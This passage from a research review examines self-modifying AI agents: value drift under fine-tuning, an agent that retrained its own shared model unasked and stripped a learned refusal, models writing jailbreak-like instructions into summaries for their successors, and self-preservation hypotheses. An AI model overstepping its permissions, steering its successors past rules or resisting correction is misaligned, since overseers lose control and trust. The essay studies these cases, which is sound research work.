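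Even so, programs could improve and stay safe. When the loop ran the full set of tests from the first iteration, all 288 lineages ended with correct programs that cost an average of 43% less than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. Repeated editing also did not always make behaviour less safe. When Zhang and colleagues had models revise how a customer-service agent uses its conversation history, the agent proposed 16 unauthorized actions in 168 trials at the start and 14 after six iterations of editing for efficiency. The high failure rates after a change of rules come from tasks in which the researchers introduced a rule that breaks a natural shortcut. Under unchanged rules, failures were common mainly in the consent tasks. When the loop edited the current version to lower costs, 48 of 72 consent lineages ended unsafe, compared with 17 of 216 in the other three kinds of task.

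### When training moves a model's values

In most of these experiments the weights stayed fixed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when changes to weights alter what a model favours. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout training and asked each copy the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. People rather than the models ran this training and chose the data, so the results only suggest what self-training might do.

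For each topic T, the researchers define a model's value v(T) as its average probabilities of supporting, staying neutral on and opposing the topic. Drift is the change in one of these probabilities between two points in training:

drift = v(T) later − v(T) earlier

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, trains a model to imitate example answers, and it changed the models' values quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with almost all of the rise in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. Although neither collection was meant to teach values, the models picked up the slant of their examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat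 answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

In the second stage, preference optimization, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. With two standard datasets, this usually changed the model's values much less. The better and worse answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length or tone. Methods such as DPO, which the self-rewarding models used, train on the difference between the two answers. If both support immigration, the pair contains little information about whether to support it.

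Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation by writing pairs whose answers took opposite stances. DPO then strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards a stance it did not. PPO, an older method that penalizes departures from the starting model, still had almost no effect on the model's views about immigration. The size of the change therefore depended on both the data and the method. Standard data could also shift views noticeably. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27 with such data, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

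A self-modifying agent could resemble either stage. If a model trains on comparisons between its own answers, those answers will often share a stance, so the training may change its values little. If it writes its own examples and imitates them, as in SEAL, it could quickly adopt any slant in them. Nobody has tested this prediction on successive generations of self-trained models. The prediction also concerns stated opinions and may not hold for refusing harmful requests. Training on coding problems made Absolute-Zero's models less safe, even though the problems expressed no opinions.

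### Changed goals, lost constraints and outdated assumptions

An agent that stops behaving safely may have acquired a new goal, lost a constraint on how it pursues the old one, or relied on an assumption that is no longer true. Experimenters can tell which of these happened by testing what restores the safe behaviour.

The permission failures that followed a change of rules came from outdated assumptions, while those under unchanged rules were ordinary programming errors. The instructions required the program to respect permissions throughout, and its shortcut did so until the rules changed. A new test and an old program were often enough to fix it. A stable goal would not prevent such failures. Even Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which never gives up its utility function, could act without permission if it kept relying on a version number whose meaning had changed. Its owner would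 still have to recheck old changes whenever the environment changed.

The memory failures look more like cases where other text overrode a constraint than cases of forgetting, because the weights had not changed and the agents in the 40 cases behaved safely as soon as the memory was gone. If the owner's goal includes the constraint, this is a loss of goal stability, but deleting or correcting a file can reverse it. The self-trained models are more worrying and closer to forgetting, because their weights had changed and further safety training recovered only part of the loss. Neither kind of agent appeared to weigh the constraint and reject it. Both resemble the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, which damages itself because it does not foresee what a change will do. They do not support the prediction in premise 4 that an agent will protect its goal.

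The customer-service agent that began to give refunds for the sake of ratings is the best candidate for a changed goal. Under pressure, agents whose goals drifted usually moved towards a rival goal that the experimenters had supplied, whereas this agent drew its rule from its own experience. It may have wanted high ratings, or it may only have learned a habit of granting refunds. An experimenter could test this by making the simulated customers give low ratings for refunds and high ratings for quick, accurate answers. An agent pursuing ratings would soon stop giving refunds, while one acting from habit would continue.

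## Self-modification that nobody asked for, and AI work on successor models

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers either told the agent to change itself or ran it in a loop that changed it. Omohundro, however, expects the drives he describes to appear without anyone asking for them. An agent that changed itself while instructed to do something else would be more direct evidence of this.

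### Retraining the model to fix a program

Irregular, an AI security research company, published such a case in September 2026. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system built on an open-weights model, one whose weights people can download and run themselves. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and a second powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded the same stored weights.

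The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language that Irregular made up. For example, a user might ask for a new column showing the rating minus 1.09, and the application had to produce the matching line of kelp. The application initially scored 0% on held-out queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new model.

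The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. Both the application and future instances of the agent would then run on the new version.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix to the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so a count of proposals would overstate how often agents replace their own model.

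Retraining also had side effects. Irregular found that a retrained model could memorize confidential data and repeat it later, even after losing access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models also became less safe, but those researchers had planned the training and tested for the damage. When an agent decides to train a model during routine maintenance, its owner may not know there is anything to test. Irregular therefore recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

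### Improving itself or finishing the task

The agent was probably just finishing its task. An easy fix to the application made retraining less likely, but an agent with a drive to improve itself would still have had a reason to retrain, because a better model would still be worth having. The retraining also concerned a language used by one application, so it would do little for a coding agent's other work.

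There is no clear sign of self-protection either. An agent that alters its successors to fix some database queries looks more like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which doesn't foresee the effects of a change, than their realistic agent, which does. But the lost refusal doesn't prove this, because an agent might foresee the loss and not mind it.

Irregular's design would provide a better test if the experimenter gave the agent two versions of the same faulty application, one running on the agent's own model and the other on a separate copy that no agent uses, and told it which was which. If the agent retrained both equally often, it would make no difference whether the model was its own. Retraining its own model more often would suggest a drive to improve itself, and retraining it less often would suggest a reluctance to be changed. The agent needs to be told because, if it doesn't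 know that it shares a model with the application, its choice to retrain that model or not can't be an attempt to improve or protect itself.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) shows that models can edit their own weights when told to. Its experiments test ability and don't show what a model would do unasked.

### What agents write to themselves

Memory offers a more common opportunity for unrequested change, because some harnesses let the agent decide what to save. The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes a test of how well agents use this freedom. In the test, Continual-ARC, an agent solves a stream of small visual puzzles, each of which returns later with a new input. The agent has 16 units for each puzzle. A wrong answer or a request for a demonstration uses 1 unit, and failing to solve the puzzle uses all 16. The agent can solve a returning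 puzzle with fewer units only by using what it saved earlier.

Three harnesses, all running GPT-6 Luna, took the test with their usual memory systems. What they chose to save barely reduced their costs, by 1.7 points at most. One harness loaded its saved skills on 524 of 525 returns, but the skills contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When told to keep one working program per puzzle, the same harnesses eliminated between 17% and 62% of the costs that learning could have avoided. These agents could improve themselves when told to but mostly didn't when left to decide, which is evidence against a strong drive to self-improve.

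More specific notes did not obviously help. On 46 returns, the agent retrieved notes that named the puzzle, and it solved 52% of these while using 72.7% of the budget. On the other 129 returns, it solved 81% and used 37.8%. The notes may not have caused the difference, since an agent might write more specific notes about puzzles it finds hard.

A more worrying kind of unrequested edit occurred while OpenAI was training new models. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models had put unauthorized instructions into these summaries. In one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model break its rules. At least one of the unauthorized instructions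 affected later behaviour.

This apparent attempt by an agent to steer its successor may have a simpler explanation in the models' reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If ignoring a rule led to a higher score, training could have favoured summaries that encouraged it, even if the model had no goal to preserve. Experimenters could test this, because an agent protecting a goal should pass on the same goal through many resets, including when doing so earns no reward.

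Neither case comes from everyday use, and searches up to December 2026 found no counts of how often deployed assistants rewrite their own persona files.

### Which self an agent would preserve

Irregular's agent kept its task but replaced its weights, so whether it preserved itself depends on what counts as the agent. *Compound Agents Agenda* (Gorbachev, 2026) accepts that agents of very different kinds will tend to develop drives such as self-preservation, but asks what they would be preserving. Current agents can consist of a model, a second model that chooses the next step, a harness and a history of interactions. Most of an agent's abilities are in the weights, but Gorbachev thinks it is far from clear that the weights are the self an agent would care about.

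Premise 4 predicts different behaviour for each possible self:

| What the agent treats as itself | What it would resist | What it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training or a replacement model | A new prompt or an empty memory |
| Prompt | Changes to its instructions or persona | A different model running the same prompt |
| Memory | Erased or rewritten notes | A new model that reads the old notes |
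| Task | Anything that stops the work | Replacement of any part, including the weights |

Irregular's agent fits the last row, but an agent with no notion of a self would fit it too. Qwen3-235B kept following its old goal after Menon and colleagues changed its standing instructions. That fits the memory row better than the prompt row, but a tendency to continue past behaviour explains the result just as well.

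*Compound Agents Agenda*, published in late November 2026, is a research proposal, and Gorbachev notes that few experiments on the question are under way. In one possible experiment, an agent would move itself to a new computer with room for only some of its parts. The four parts are its weights, prompt, memory and task, which make six pairs, and for each pair the agent would choose which part to keep and which to replace. The experimenter would have to make the replacements equally good for the agent's work, so that the agent couldn't choose by usefulness alone.

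An agent choosing at random would give six answers that fit a single ranking in 24 of 64 cases, or 37.5%, so one consistent set of answers would be weak evidence of a stable ranking. The experimenter would have to reword the questions, ask them again, and check that the ranking stayed the same. Repeating this test after every iteration of a self-modifying agent would show whether successive versions were developing a stable self to protect.

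### AI that helps build its successors

AI companies also run a slower loop, using their current models to develop the next ones. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. This doesn't mean Claude did 80% of the research. If programming took half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would only double the speed of the work.

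METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

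The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

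Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the case depends partly on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

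The acceleration matters for safety whatever it shows about coherence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why successors are weak evidence about coherence

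METR measured how fast models' abilities were improving, which is not direct evidence of whether their preferences were becoming more consistent or their goals more stable. The loop also differs from the one in the old argument because, although Claude can write code for training its successor, people still have a large say in what the training rewards, what data it uses and which model the company releases.

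New training also makes the source of a trait harder to identify. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a researcher can often trace a trait to the edit that introduced it, but a new model may have new weights, new data and a new training objective all at once. If the next Claude had fewer cycles in its preferences, the reason might be that it was larger, since Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models that had never modified themselves. Or its developers might have trained it to answer more consistently. Neither explanation requires the older model to have noticed an inconsistency and repaired it.

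Researchers could isolate the older model's influence by training two small successors in the same way, except that people would replace the older model's contributions in one of them. They could then compare the successors' preferences, since Kim and Choi found that a judge can pass on a preference through training on unrelated text. However, Roe and colleagues found that inherited traits usually held steady or faded when each generation started again from the original model. Growing coherence would require traits to accumulate across generations, not just pass from one to the next.

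Giving AI more control over the loop would not necessarily make its research more coherent. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers. The agents could do the engineering but did not change course when an approach was obviously failing. An agent like this might repeat the same mistake for months, and its error consistency would be high only because it failed to respond to evidence.

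### Rare events and missing comparisons

Observing AI systems at work can reveal behaviour that is too rare for an experiment to catch. If an agent makes a certain unrequested edit once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs in one of every 10,000 runs, the chance of it appearing at least once in 54 runs, the number in Stroganov's study, is about 0.5%. A company that logged a million runs would expect to see about 100 cases. Observation can also cover situations that an experimenter could not safely recreate, such as an agent with access to a company's real systems.

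But observation alone usually leaves the cause uncertain. We can't calculate a rate from the 27 summaries in OpenAI's training run without the total number of summaries, and we can't tell whether the reward produced those 27 without a comparable run that used a different reward. METR had a similar problem, because it couldn't compare Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI.

Experiments can provide these comparisons. Irregular could vary the agent's tools or offer an easier fix and see how its proposals changed. However, Irregular chose what the agent could access and gave it a problem that training could solve, so the study doesn't show how often agents in ordinary companies would retrain their own models. Researchers could combine the two approaches by starting with an unrequested edit found in a company's logs. They would restore the files to their state before the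 edit and run the agent many times, with the edit affecting its own model or memory in half the runs and another system's in the rest.
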